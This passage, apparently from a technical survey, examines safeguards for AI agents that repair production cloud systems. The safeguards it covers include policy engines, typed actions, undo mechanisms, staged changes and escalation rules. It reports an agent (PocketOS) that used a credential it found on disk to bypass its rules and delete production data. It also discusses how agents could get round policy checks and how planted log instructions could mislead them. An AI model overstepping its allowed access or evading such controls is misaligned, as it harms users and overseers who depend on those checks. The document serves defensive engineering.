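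AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes another solution, Rex. The agent writes its script in a small language that can access the machine only through operations Rex provides. Rex checks each operation against a Cedar policy just before performing it, so a script that may only read logs can't delete them. Because the checks happen one at a time, a script can fail halfway through. It might stop a service, be denied permission to change the configuration, and leave the service down. A team can also replace the agent's general shell with typed actions, each with a fixed meaning.

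### Facts that have gone out of date

The limit of two payment pods made sense when the service had six. If someone scales the service down to two overnight, restarting both takes it offline, and OPA still returns "allow". If the service map doesn't yet show that a new service depends on an old one, a rule may let the agent shut the old one down. An outdated list of owners could send the approval request to a team that no longer owns the service.

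For facts that a live system can supply, the enforcement point should fetch them when it makes the request. The team could replace the fixed limit in the small-restart block with these two conditions:

```rego
input.pods_at_once * 3 <= input.pods_running
time.now_ns() - input.counted_at_ns < 30000000000
```

The first limits the restart to a third of the running pods. The second requires a pod count less than 30 seconds old. If the count is missing or too old, the block does not apply and OPA returns "ask".

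Even a fact that was current when the policy engine made its decision can change before the agent acts, which is how the DynamoDB enactors applied an outdated plan. Waiting for human approval makes this delay much longer, so the enforcement point should fetch the facts and evaluate the request again after the engineer approves. Kubernetes can partly guard against this by rejecting an update if the object has changed since the agent read it.

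Service maps are harder to keep current. Teams often build them from traces, which contain only the calls made while tracing was on, so a billing job that runs once a month could easily be missing. There seem to be no published figures on how often stale facts lead a policy engine to allow a harmful action, so it's hard to say how much effort this problem deserves compared with the others.

### A route without a rule

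The PocketOS agent used a token it had found on disk, and no rule on its normal tools would have stopped it. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), another system for checking agents' actions, explicitly assumes, as it must, that no action can have an outside effect without passing the check first. A policy can't make this true, because that depends on how the team has set up its credentials and networks.

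A single vendor's product can also have gaps. AWS warns that temporal policies do not control requests from a gateway to agents or tools hosted in a different AWS account or region. Companies often keep production in a separate account for safety, so this could affect the systems they most want to protect. If a request passes through the customer's own Kubernetes cluster, the customer must also write code to forward the token that links the request to its session.

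The main remedy is to leave the agent with no other credentials. A team can check this by comparing the cloud provider's log of calls with the policy engine's decision log. If the agent's account made a change with no matching decision, the agent has bypassed the engine. To catch the agent using another account's token, the team also has to check the calls made by every account whose credentials the agent could reach. The comparison finds a bypass only after it has happened, which is too late to save a deleted volume but still useful if the first bypass was harmless.

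Sistla and colleagues suggest banning what a monitor can't trace, such as background jobs and database connections. That may be reasonable for a coding agent, but it would rule out much of the work of an agent that repairs databases.

### Mistakes in the rules

RegoMender, which repaired 77.9% of real Rego defects well enough to pass their tests, shows how hard such mistakes can be to find. One language-model agent diagnoses the error, a second edits the policy, and a third decides what to do next. After each edit, RegoMender runs OPA's checker and then the policy's tests. If the same error persists for five rounds, it goes back to an earlier version, and it gives up after 30 rounds.

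The repeated checking matters because one mistake often hides another. In 698 of the 1,159 defects that Zhang and colleagues collected, fixing the first error exposed an error of a different kind. One policy used outdated syntax. Fixing that exposed an import of a file that had moved, and then a comparison of two incompatible types. After those fixes, OPA ran the policy without errors, but the policy still had no rule against running containers as root, the account with full control of a machine, so it would have let insecure pods in.

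Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a repair is right either. GPT-5.4 compared the repairs with the developers' own fixes and classified 76.0% of the defects as having a repair that passed the tests and preserved the policy's intent, so roughly one in forty of the repairs that passed changed the policy in an unintended way. This estimate is rough, because GPT-5.4's classifications differed from those of human experts on 3.3% of a sample, which is more than one in forty (2.5%). On the hardest defects, only 54.8% of repairs passed the tests at all. Some of the remaining failures involved private files that RegoMender couldn't read, and in others it ran out of rounds.

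A policy written from scratch is harder to check, because it may have no tests and no earlier version. In June 2026, Mondl and colleagues published a system that turns written instructions into Cedar policies. To limit some mistakes, a program first derives a schema from the agent's tools, listing the actions and fields that a rule may mention. Gemini 3 Pro then drafts the rules, and it gets up to three more attempts if Cedar's tools find an error.

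The resulting policy blocked every run that tried to change a medical record on tasks designed to provoke violations. It also blocked nearly all such runs on ordinary tasks, so the result is little evidence that the policy can distinguish harmful changes from legitimate ones.

Comments in the published rules describe several mistakes in earlier versions. One rule blocked urgent orders even when the user had asked for one. Another was supposed to stop overly large queries but listed only particular sizes, so a query for 75 or 1,000 records got through. The new version forbids anything above 50, a limit the researchers chose because the original only requires retrieving what is needed. The faulty rules were presumably all valid Cedar, so a syntax check would not have found the mistakes.

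Cedar's analysis doesn't cover the separate program that makes some of the difficult judgements. Cedar has no memory, so this program works out whether a change is a duplicate, or whether the user asked for urgency, partly by looking for words such as "asap". Four of the policy's eight sections produced no rules, because they concern matters such as clinical reasoning and how the agent presents itself.

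### Who reviews a rule that a model wrote?

AWS's tool for writing Dogwood rules returns each rule next to the sentence it came from. AWS says its automatic checks do not confirm that a rule matches what its author meant, and leaves that judgement to the document's owner. AWS also tells customers to review the Cedar policies generated by *StartPolicyGeneration* before creating them, and deletes unused drafts after seven days. But customers can set AgentCore to ignore all findings from Cedar's analyser.

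The document's owner may not be able to read Cedar, and an engineer who can read it may not know what the owner meant. For example, "no more than three restarts an hour" could apply to each service or to each agent, and could include or exclude failed attempts. A model can write a valid rule for any of these readings.

The owner of the service should therefore review the policy's decisions as well as its code. A short list of requests near the limit would be enough to test the restart rule: a fourth restart, a third after one has failed, and a restart of a different service. If the owner disagrees with any of the decisions, the rule is wrong, even if the code looks right. Someone who knows the policy language should still read the code, because a list of examples can miss an overly broad permission. Neither AWS nor Mondl and colleagues report how often human reviewers catch a wrong rule,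 so teams shouldn't assume review makes a generated policy safe.

### What to leave to rules

Rules are most dependable when they forbid something regardless of the incident. A ban on deleting storage, for example, doesn't depend on a diagnosis or an up-to-date count of pods. If the agent has no other credentials and the engine fails closed, the ban is about as close to a guarantee as a team can get. Limits on the size and frequency of repairs are nearly as strong if the engine uses facts from the live system and counts repairs by every agent.

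No rule can establish that the payment service needs a rollback rather than another restart. That takes a good diagnosis beforehand and a check afterwards that users' payments are going through. Some actions that the rules allow will be mistakes, so the team also has to limit how much each action can affect and make sure someone can undo it.

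## How can a wrong action be kept small and undone?

If a policy engine allows a mistaken repair, the damage depends on how many services the repair reaches and how quickly someone reverses it. Engineers can influence both in advance by giving the agent a short list of actions with known effects and by saving the state that each action replaces.

### Seven typed actions

*Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a system in which agents can only request one of seven typed actions and can't run commands. Each action has a fixed name, a target service and a few parameters. A small program called the microkernel checks the requests and carries them out, and it is the only part of the system with permission to change anything.

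Every action has an effect type, which determines what the microkernel can do if something goes wrong. A *restartable* action is safe to repeat. A *reversible* action has an exact opposite that the microkernel can derive, such as removing two copies after adding two. A *compensatable* action needs a separate clean-up step, which the plan has to include. An *irreversible* action cannot be undone, and the microkernel blocks it unless an operator explicitly authorises it. None of the seven actions is irreversible.

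| Action | Effect type | How the microkernel recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a service | Restartable | Restart it again |
| Drain its traffic | Compensatable | Restore the traffic |
| Restore its traffic | Reversible | Drain it again |
| Cut off calls to an unstable dependency | Reversible | Return to the default |
| Limit its rate of requests | Reversible | Remove the limit |
| Add or remove copies | Reversible | Change the number back |
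| Roll back its configuration | Compensatable | Put back the configuration it replaced |

These labels describe the recovery procedure and give little information about the harm an action may do. For example, a restart can't be undone even when the label is "restartable", because the program loses whatever it held in memory.

### Which services a plan may touch

Restarting one service also disturbs the services that call it. In request traces from Alibaba, Bindschaedler found that one restart affects a median of 8 services, with a 99th percentile of 59 and a maximum of 177. Engineers can't make a permanent list of safe restarts, because the pattern of calls changes whenever a team switches on a feature or redirects traffic.

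The system therefore uses recent traces to work out a recovery group, the set of services that a plan may restart together:

1. It builds a map of which services called which during the incident.
2. Starting from the failing service, it adds every service that this one calls, directly or through others.
3. It treats services that call each other in a loop as a single unit.
4. It orders the restarts so that a service comes back before its callers, which would otherwise send retries to something that isn't ready.
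5. It caps the group at 30 services, flags larger groups for review, and requires the plan to drain traffic from any service with more than 20 callers.

On the Alibaba data, this took at most 21 milliseconds in 99% of cases. About four in five groups contained only one service. The median blast radius can still be 8 because a group contains the services that the failing one depends on, while the blast radius also includes those that depend on it.

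The accuracy of the groups depends on the quality of the traces. On a demonstration application with a known call map, every service in the inferred groups was a real dependency, but the groups missed 6% of the dependencies. If a company records only half its traces, 46% of the connections are visible. Bindschaedler considers a group that is too small more dangerous than one that is too large, because the agent may restart a service without others that need to restart with it.

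### One plan from proposal to execution

Suppose the payment service whose cache grows without limit has 25 callers, and errors in that service trigger the agents. A read-only diagnosis agent reports high memory use. A planning agent then proposes restarting both checkout and payments.

The microkernel rejects the plan. Checkout calls payments, but payments doesn't call checkout, so checkout is outside the recovery group. In Bindschaedler's format, the planner would receive this message:

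`REJECT: out_of_scope("svc/checkout" not in recovery_group)`

The planner has up to three attempts. Its second plan is to drain traffic from payments, restart payments and restore the traffic. The microkernel accepts the plan after checking permissions, scope, effect types, rate limits and conflicts with other plans. A third agent, the verifier, then reads the plan and can still refuse it.

Before acting, the microkernel locks the payment service so that its other plans can't change it, and checks that the plan's stated preconditions still hold. It records each completed step in a journal, so that after a crash it can finish the plan or reverse it. If the restart fails, it runs the compensation and restores the traffic. If the compensation also fails, it alerts an engineer and stops.

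Giving a reason for the rejection lets the planner correct the plan without human help. In 90 live runs, the planner repaired every rejected plan within the three attempts. But the accepted plan in this example is only a restart, which leaves the faulty release in place. If the errors had appeared in checkout first, the recovery group would have included both services, and the microkernel could have accepted the unnecessary restart.

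### How much harm did this prevent?

Bindschaedler compared three arrangements on simulated incidents based on the Alibaba traces and on live faults in a demonstration social network with ten services. An action counted as harmful if it raised latency or errors by more than 10% for over 30 seconds.

| What the agent could use | Harmful, simulated | Harmful, live |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commands | 77 of 100 | 27 of 30 |
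| Typed actions | 24 of 100 | 0 of 30 |
| Typed actions and a verifier | 4 of 100 | 0 of 50 |

The full drop from 77% to 4% requires both safeguards. Typed actions account for most of it, and the rest comes from the verifier, which is a language model and can make mistakes. The simulation used worst-case assumptions about how damage spreads from busy services, which may explain why typed actions caused harm in the simulation but not in the live runs.

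The live comparison is small, so the true rate of harm could be as high as 7% at the 95% confidence level, even though none occurred in 50 runs. A further 205 live runs, with other random seeds, other faults and a second application, also produced no harm. However, both applications were small and received only about 30 requests a second. All the agents used GPT-4, and a newer model might do less damage with ordinary commands, so the benefit of typed actions today could be smaller than 90 percentage points.

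The definition of harm is also lenient. It excludes the first five seconds after an action, and its baseline is the minute before the agent acted, when the service may already have been failing.

Bindschaedler assumes the agent makes mistakes but is not hostile, and doesn't try to defend against false telemetry or instructions that an attacker has planted in a log. Either could mislead the agent into draining a healthy service, since draining is on the list of permitted actions.

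The system doesn't save much time. Services that receive outside traffic recovered in 73.4 seconds, compared with 75.1 when Kubernetes restarted the failed pods by itself. Other services took about 23 seconds instead of 10, because the models needed 13 seconds to produce and check a plan. Kubernetes should probably handle simple crashes alone.

### Try, measure and undo

STRATUS, one of the agents in the SREGym tests, has more freedom. It can use most Kubernetes commands and undoes whatever makes the system worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, call the guarantee behind this Transactional Non-Regression: after each attempted repair, the system must be no worse than it was before the agent started. They measure how bad a state *s* is by its severity:

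μ(*s*) = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*

*A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service-level agreements (promises to customers), and *L* the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w* are positive. If the whole system is down, μ is infinite.

The agent groups up to 20 commands into a transaction. It saves the current state, runs the commands and measures the severity again. If the severity is no higher than before, the agent keeps the changes. Otherwise it undoes all of them.

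In one example, the agent shuts down a service, installs a faulty version and starts it again. Severity rises from 15 to 24 to 30, so the agent undoes the transaction and severity returns to 15. Moving work off a failing machine raises severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, so the agent keeps that change. A rule against any temporary increase would have blocked this repair.

The proof is by induction. Reading telemetry changes nothing, a transaction that the agent keeps doesn't raise severity, and one that it undoes restores the earlier state. Between transactions, severity therefore never exceeds its starting value. This depends on three assumptions:

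- **A single writer.** Only one agent can change the system at a time. STRATUS uses a lock to enforce this among its own agents.
- **Faithful undo.** Undoing a transaction restores the saved state exactly. STRATUS saves each object before changing it and restores the most recent change first. It turns a file deletion into a move to a backup volume, and it refuses destructive commands such as deleting a namespace.
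- **Bounded risk.** A transaction has a maximum length, which STRATUS sets at 20 commands.

The rule keeps a change even if μ stays the same, so useless changes can accumulate. It ensures only that the system doesn't get worse as measured by μ, although Chen and colleagues describe the agent as continually improving the system.

Undoing failed repairs clearly helped on one benchmark, AIOpsLab. With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of the 13 repair problems, against 6 for the next best agent. STRATUS solved 3 when it could retry but not undo, and 2 when it had only one attempt. A failed repair often leaves the system harder to fix, so undoing it gives the next attempt a better chance.

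On ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems with or without undo. This is weak evidence about whether undo helps, because restarts alone can pass eight of those problems.

More attempts also take more time. STRATUS averaged 13.5 minutes per AIOpsLab problem, compared with under four for the runner-up, and retried at least five times on more than 30% of problems. On a live service, users would experience every failed attempt until the agent undid it.

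### Where the guarantee breaks

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult in practice and that STRATUS doesn't handle changes that other programs or people make while it is working. Either problem can arise in an ordinary incident.

Restoring saved settings can also undo a deployment that happened after the save. Suppose the agent saves the payment service's settings at version 41 and then changes a timeout. Two minutes later, the team's release software installs version 42. Severity then rises, so the agent restores the saved settings, which include the version number. This returns the service to version 41, though nobody asked for that. The agent's lock doesn't prevent this because the release software doesn't use it. Kubernetes can reject an update based on an outdated copy, but then the agent can't use its saved state to undo the timeout change. *DART* (2026) addresses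 a related problem by choosing only rollbacks that preserve work completed since the mistake.

An action that sends messages can't be fully undone. If an agent restarts a stuck queue and the queue sends 5,000 customers a second order confirmation, restoring the queue won't recall the emails. The team can only compensate, perhaps by sending an apology. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that any rule permitting an action with side effects should also specify how to compensate for them. Writing such a rule at least makes a team notice when no compensation exists. Few systems do this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

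Sometimes the agent can't tell whether there is anything to undo, because a server may complete a request but lose the connection before confirming it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated such failures in 12 workflows, including payments and database changes. Software that simply retried the request caused duplicate effects in 53% of trials.

The usual remedy for duplicate requests is an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and ignore it. In tests, keys prevented all duplicates in the three workflows whose servers supported them, but the overall duplicate rate fell only to 45% because most of the servers lacked that support. The main tests used small models, though a better model would not by itself make a server recognise a repeated request. Asking Kubernetes for "eight copies" is safer for an agent than asking for "two more copies",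 because repeating the first request has no further effect.

The third assumption is weak because a limit of 20 commands doesn't restrict how much each command can do. The PocketOS agent deleted the production data with a single request. STRATUS has rules to block such commands, but Chen and colleagues concede that the rules may not cover all of them. They also based the limit on how many steps the agents needed to succeed, so it doesn't measure acceptable damage.

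Restoring old data can be destructive too. If the agent restores a database at 2:10 from a copy made at 2:00, it erases every order customers placed in those ten minutes.

The proof also assumes that the system changes only when an agent acts. In the payment example, memory keeps filling while the agent reads logs, so severity can pass its starting value without any action. The agent might then undo a useful repair because the original fault got worse, or keep a harmful one because traffic fell. The guarantee would be more accurate if it covered only the damage the agent adds, but that is much harder to measure.

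### Previewing an action

A dry run can catch some mistakes before they need undoing. STRATUS uses Kubernetes's dry-run option where a command supports it, so the agent can correct the command or drop it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require every interface that Google's agents use to offer a dry-run option.

A dry run shows which objects would change, but not how the change would affect users. For a restart of all six payment pods, it could list the pods but not show that the checkout service would flood them with retries as they came back.

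Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, try to predict these effects with a simulation. Their system, GuardedAct, replaces each service with a simple stand-in, replays the last five minutes of telemetry, applies the proposed action and follows its effects for 60 simulated seconds. It then asks a person if a numerical risk score is too high, and otherwise runs the action.

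The GuardedAct team tested the system with five kinds of fault, 100 times each, and measured the share of previously healthy services that got worse after the repair. It was 25.6% when a language model acted directly, 14.2% when the model could use only typed actions, and 5.2% with simulation and the risk score. Typed actions alone were much less protective here than in Bindschaedler's live runs, but the two teams defined harm differently, and GuardedAct has no recovery groups to limit where an action may be applied.

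The simulation added about eight seconds to each repair. The whole improvement can't be credited to the simulation, because the full system also passed 35% of its actions to people. Cai and colleagues point out that an action on the wrong service can still look safe in the simulation and run automatically.

In their results, when a repair left the service unhealthy, attempts to roll it back succeeded 55% of the time for the unrestricted model and 90% for GuardedAct, which checks beforehand whether a rollback is feasible. A guarantee that assumes undo faithfully restores the earlier state would not have held in the 10% of cases where GuardedAct's rollback failed.

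### Starting small

Staged application, often called a canary release, sends a small share of traffic to the changed version and compares the results with the rest before extending the change. Suppose a payment service handles 100 payments a second, split evenly across six pods, and a bad change makes every payment fail on the pods it reaches. If the agent takes two minutes to notice and undo the change, 12,000 payments fail if it changed all six pods, and 2,000 fail if it changed only one.

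A smaller stage takes longer to reveal a rare fault, so it isn't always better. If the change breaks one payment in a thousand, the team needs about 3,000 payments on the changed version for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). One pod out of six handles that many in three minutes, while a stage with 1% of traffic takes 50 minutes. Meanwhile, the original fault still affects everyone else. Slow faults like the endless cache may not show up in either stage. Some changes, such as one to a database that every copy shares, can't be staged by traffic.

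*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) limits the size of each action. Its system for Kubernetes can add one copy of a service, increase the service's processor allowance by a tenth of a core, evict one pod or restore an earlier version. In a replay of 78 proposals from language models, the system refused one that asked for three extra copies.

For the first two actions only, ARBITER saves the earlier settings and restores them automatically if pods stop being ready. Nothing automatically reverses an eviction or a rollback. A pod can pass a readiness check while it is still too slow for users, so the check would miss some harmful changes. Habibi and Leon-Garcia did not test staged traffic.

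*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) adds a check before any drain or restart. Its agent, which works on large networks, confirms that there is enough spare equipment to take over and that no other operation in progress would make the loss worse. Checking other operations matters because an action that is small on its own may be one of several happening at once.

### Slowing down and stopping

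Cloud systems needed rate limits before agents began repairing them. In February 2017, an Amazon engineer following an established procedure mistyped one input to a command and removed more servers than intended, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*. A cap on the number of servers removed would have contained the mistake, whether a person or an agent had entered the command.

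Rate limits also slow down correct repairs. If the agent may replace only one payment pod every five minutes, rolling back all six takes about half an hour. Teams could set a looser limit for returning to a version that recently worked and a stricter one for removing capacity.

A circuit breaker stops activity altogether when something looks wrong. Bindschaedler's list includes one that cuts off calls to an unstable service, which would have stopped checkout's retries from overloading payments. Papapanagiotou and colleagues use a breaker on the agent itself, to halt it if it gets stuck in a loop or uses too many resources. They also require that people can interrupt any of the agent's actions, but an interruption can leave a repair half finished. If the agent is interrupted after draining the payment service but before restoring its traffic, somebody still has to restore the traffic.

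### When the rollback does the harm

A rollback can remove security patches added since the old version, even though returning to a version that has already worked in production seems like the safest repair. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem, after pull requests, the sets of code changes that developers submit for review. They expect the problem to get worse as AI tools increase the number of changes between one good version and the next.

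Suppose version 41 of the payment service introduced the endless cache and version 42 fixed a security hole. Rolling back to version 40 stops the memory growth, lowers latency and clears the alerts, but it also reopens the hole, which attackers may have read about in version 42's release notes. STRATUS would keep this change because its severity measure counts only alerts, broken agreements and unhealthy machines, not open security holes. A policy that limits rollbacks to one release helps a little, but a single release can contain dozens of changes.

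Instead of rolling back a release, a team can switch off the faulty feature and leave the rest alone, if developers built in a switch. It can also fix forward, which means writing and deploying a small patch. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want AI to generate such patches quickly but report no results for this. An untested patch during an outage could easily be riskier than a rollback. Before doing either, a team can have its release software list the security fixes that a rollback would remove and require approval if there are any.

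An agent that crashes and resumes from an earlier copy of its memory may repeat a restart it has no record of performing, or regain a permission it has already used up. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called ACRFence that guards against both by keeping a separate log of irreversible effects. The paper reviews several such recovery systems and concludes that none removes the need to sort out effects that have already reached outside services.

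### Damage before the undo

A fully reversible action can still do damage before anyone reverses it. When STRATUS undoes the faulty installation, severity returns to 15, but that doesn't help customers whose payments failed while it was 30. Chen and colleagues call the values in between "hidden" because the other agents don't see them, though users still experience the effects.

The October 2025 AWS outage shows how an automated system can repeat a wrong action on a large scale, even without a language model. According to AWS, the health-check system for its network load balancers began checking new servers before their network settings had arrived. The checks failed on some healthy servers and then passed, so the system kept removing equipment from service and putting it back. Each removal was easy to reverse, and the system often reversed it at the next check.

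But the constant switching overloaded the health checks, which triggered automatic failovers that removed more capacity. Some customers' applications no longer had enough to handle their traffic. AWS detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and at 9:36 its engineers turned off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy equipment back into service. AWS has since said it will limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove in this way.

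## When should an agent stop and ask a person?

An agent can ask a person too rarely or too often. A person needs to decide on some actions before they run, because undoing them comes too late for customers whose payments have already failed. But the fault continues while a request waits, and the engineer who answers may have to wake up or leave another incident.

### The fixed rule and its load

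The simplest policy is a fixed rule, such as this one from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026):

Escalate if *p* < τ, or the action is irreversible, or its cost exceeds *B*

Here *p* is the estimated chance that the action will succeed, τ is the lowest chance the team accepts, and *B* is a spending limit. For an operations agent, a limit on blast radius would be more useful than *B*.

The main strength of such a rule is that its last two conditions don't depend on the agent's confidence. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only staging. A confident guess can satisfy the first condition, but deleting a volume would still have required approval. *Think Before You Act* (2026) likewise requires confirmation of every irreversible action, even one that seems to comply with all the other rules. A fixed rule is also easy to write into a policy engine and test.

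In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a personal setup in which service restarts are approved in advance, but deleting a branch or a whole folder needs fresh confirmation every time. Jarmak recommends an "approval floor", under which irreversible or far-reaching actions always need approval, regardless of the agent's past successes.

Deciding which actions count as irreversible is difficult. GuardedAct, by Cai and colleagues, gives restarts a reversibility score of only 0.10 out of 1, the lowest of its five actions, and configuration rollbacks 0.90. A team that required approval for actions with low scores would need an engineer to approve every restart, which is the agent's most routine repair.

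GuardedAct combines reversibility *r* with the simulated blast radius *B* in one score:

*RC* = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

*B*max is the largest blast radius among the candidate actions for the incident. The action runs if *RC* is at least θ, a threshold the team sets, and otherwise goes to a person. Raising θ from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the harm rate from 12% to under 2%, but increased the share of actions that people reviewed from 5% to 80%. The recovery rate fell from 94% to 65%, which Cai and colleagues attribute to the extra escalations. They counted a service as recovered only if it was healthy within five minutes, so a slow answer from a person could lead to a failed recovery, just as a bad repair could.

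At the default θ = 0.6, a team whose agent proposed 100 repairs a day would have to review about 35. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that users who get too many prompts start approving them by reflex. The next section examines how well approvers judge.

Combining the risks in one score also has odd effects. A configuration rollback always scores at least 0.90, so at the default threshold it never needs approval, however many services it might degrade. A restart that is the only candidate always scores 0.10 and always needs approval, even if it would affect almost nothing.

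### Repairing under a cap

Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, keep the risks separate. At each step, their agent can execute a candidate repair, escalate, wait for more evidence, or deliberately do nothing. Doing nothing can be right, as with the brief disturbances in SREGym that cleared up by themselves. The agent's objective is to:

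maximise E[Σ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)], subject to E[Σ γᵗ *c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] ≤ ε

In this formula, *s* is the system's state and *a* is the chosen action. The reward *r* is 1 if the action resolves the incident, 0 for a partial fix or an escalation, and negative if a repair fails or makes things worse. The cost *c* is 1 for a false remediation and 0 otherwise. E is the expected value, and γ is a discount that gives later steps less weight. In words, the agent should resolve as many incidents as it can while keeping expected false remediation at or below ε, a cap the operator chooses.

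A cap on the rate of false remediation prevents successful repairs from making up for any number of harmful ones, as they could if each harmful repair only carried a fixed penalty. During training, the software penalizes false remediation, raising the penalty while the rate is above the cap and lowering it when the rate is below.

But a cap on the average doesn't rule out one disastrous action among many good ones. Before executing anything, the system therefore estimates three risks:

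- **Blast radius**, *b*, is the expected share of services whose health will suffer within 60 seconds. A model estimates it by following the map of dependencies.
- **Irreversibility** is 1 − ρ, where ρ is the estimated chance that a rollback would succeed in time.
- **Uncertainty**, *u*, is the amount of disagreement between five models that predict the outcome.

The action may run only if *b* ≤ τ₁, 1 − ρ ≤ τ₂ and *u* ≤ τ₃, where each limit τ can vary with the circumstances. Exceeding any one limit blocks the action, no matter how good the other scores are.

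Dai and colleagues give a pair of actions that a success estimate can't tell apart:

| | Restart the database | Clear a cache |
|---|---|---|
| Expected success | 70% | 70% |
| Blast radius | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Reversibility (ρ) | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Irreversibility (1 − ρ) | 0.75 | 0.02 |

The database restart and the cache action each fail about three times in ten. But in a system of 41 services, their scores mean that the restart would disturb about 29 services and the cache action about four. A failed restart would also have only a one-in-four chance of being undone. Dai and colleagues report a limit of 0.55 on irreversibility for another incident. With that limit, the system would block the restart on its irreversibility score alone, while the cache action would be well within the limit.

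Averaging the three scores could hide such a risk. Suppose deleting a little-used volume scores 0.05 for blast radius, 0.95 for irreversibility and 0.05 for uncertainty. The average is 0.35, so the deletion looks safer than an action that scores 0.40 on all three, even though nobody could get the data back.

The system picks the action with the highest estimated value from those that pass, an estimate based partly on the eight most similar past incidents. It executes this action only if the value exceeds the estimated benefit of escalating. A separate gate calculates that benefit from the on-call load, the severity of the incident, the confidence in the diagnosis, and how important and central the service is. If no action passes, the system escalates or waits.

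In one test, a network fault cut off a payment service. The runbook specified a restart, which risked corrupting transactions in progress and affecting six other services. The restart's estimated irreversibility was 0.59, above the limit of 0.55, so the system blocked it. The system drained the service's connections instead, and the incident was over in 52 seconds. The restart exceeded the limit by only 0.04, so the good result depended on a fairly precise estimate.

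### What the test bed measured

Dai and colleagues tested the system on Train Ticket, a demonstration application with 41 services. They injected 11 kinds of fault, each into a single service, and offered 12 possible repairs. These are the main results:

| Method | Resolved | False remediation rate | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with no gate | 72.4% | 0.214 | 0% |
| Runbook | 76.1% | 0.183 | 0% |
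| Full system, but with a fixed escalation threshold | 77.9% | 0.124 | 43.8% |
| Full system with the adaptive gate | 78.6% | 0.112 | 36.5% |

The adaptive gate did better than the fixed threshold and escalated fewer cases. When Dai and colleagues adjusted both to escalate about 34% of decisions, false remediation was 0.114 with the adaptive gate and 0.141 with the fixed threshold. This is good evidence that the adaptive gate selected better cases to escalate, at least on this test bed.

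The comparison with the runbook is much harder to interpret. "Resolved" includes incidents that a person fixed after an escalation, so 78.6% isn't the agent's own success rate. When Dai and colleagues tightened the cap to 0.05, the share of incidents resolved rose to 80.3%, but escalations rose to 48.2%.

The false remediation rate has a similar problem because it appears to cover all decisions, including those in which the agent executed nothing. If so, the agent executed repairs in at most 63.5% of decisions, and at least 17.6% of those repairs were false remediations (0.112 ÷ 0.635), compared with 18.3% for the runbook, which never escalates. Most of the agent's apparent gain in safety over the runbook could then come from acting less often. That may still be worthwhile, but a person has to handle the remaining cases.

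The system also exceeded the cap set in training, with a rate of 0.112 against a cap of 0.10. When the cap was 0.05, the rate was 0.078. Dai and colleagues call the cap a hard requirement but acknowledge that they cannot formally guarantee it, since real incidents may differ from the training data. A team that can tolerate a rate of at most 0.05 would have to set the cap below 0.05 and measure the result.

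Training involved only a simulated operator, whose past decisions were random a quarter of the time and otherwise favoured repairs that suited the fault. Dai and colleagues don't say how long this operator took to answer an escalation. It presumably answered quickly, because the average time to recovery was shorter than the runbook's even with over a third of decisions escalated. At night, a real engineer could take several minutes just to reach a laptop.

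The diagnosis was also easier than in many real incidents, because each fault had one known cause. When Dai and colleagues replaced 30% of the diagnoses with random ones, false remediation rose to 0.151. The three limits still blocked some dangerous repairs, but they couldn't make up for wrong diagnoses.

### Should the agent ask less when people are busy?

The adaptive gate escalates less as the on-call team's load grows. It escalated 27.8% of decisions at a load of 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and 2.8% at 0.8. With the fixed threshold, the figures were 37.1% and 7.2%. Google's system instead requires human approval for more actions when production looks abnormal (a later section explains how). A major outage usually overloads the staff and makes production abnormal at the same time, so the adaptive gate would escalate less in the same situation where Google's system would require more approvals.

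The case for asking less comes from queueing. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that can answer a question itself or pass it to a busy expert. If *h* is the chance that the model is right, the best policy is to ask when:

*C* × (1 − *h*) > *M*(*q*)

*C* is the loss from a wrong answer, and *M*(*q*) is the loss from adding a case to a queue that already holds *q* cases. *M*(*q*) includes the expert's time and the delay to the new case and later ones.

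Suppose a wrong repair costs 100, a review costs 5, and each minute of waiting costs 2. An engineer has an even chance of finishing a case in any given minute. For the last case of a shift, *M* is 7 if the queue is empty, so the agent should ask when the chance of a mistake is above 7%. If nine cases are waiting, *M* is 43, and the agent should ask only when that chance is above 43%.

Companies already make this kind of adjustment. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) mentions that OpenTable's customer service agents follow escalation rules with thresholds that staff can change when short-handed.

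Saketos and colleagues' calculation assumes that the difficulty of cases is unrelated to how busy the experts are, and that every wrong answer has the same cost. These assumptions often fail in operations. In an outage, the engineers may be busy because the system is behaving in ways nobody has seen. The agent is then more likely to be wrong, and a mistake can do more damage because there is less spare capacity. If the outage raises the cost of a wrong repair from 100 to 500, the threshold with nine cases waiting falls from 43% to 8.6%, close to its value with an empty queue. But the cost of waiting also rises during an outage, which pushes the threshold back up, so the formula alone can't settle the dispute.

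In Google's approach, Papapanagiotou and colleagues assess each action against current deployments, active incidents, the remaining error budget and the time of day, so they treat a drain as riskier during a regional peak.

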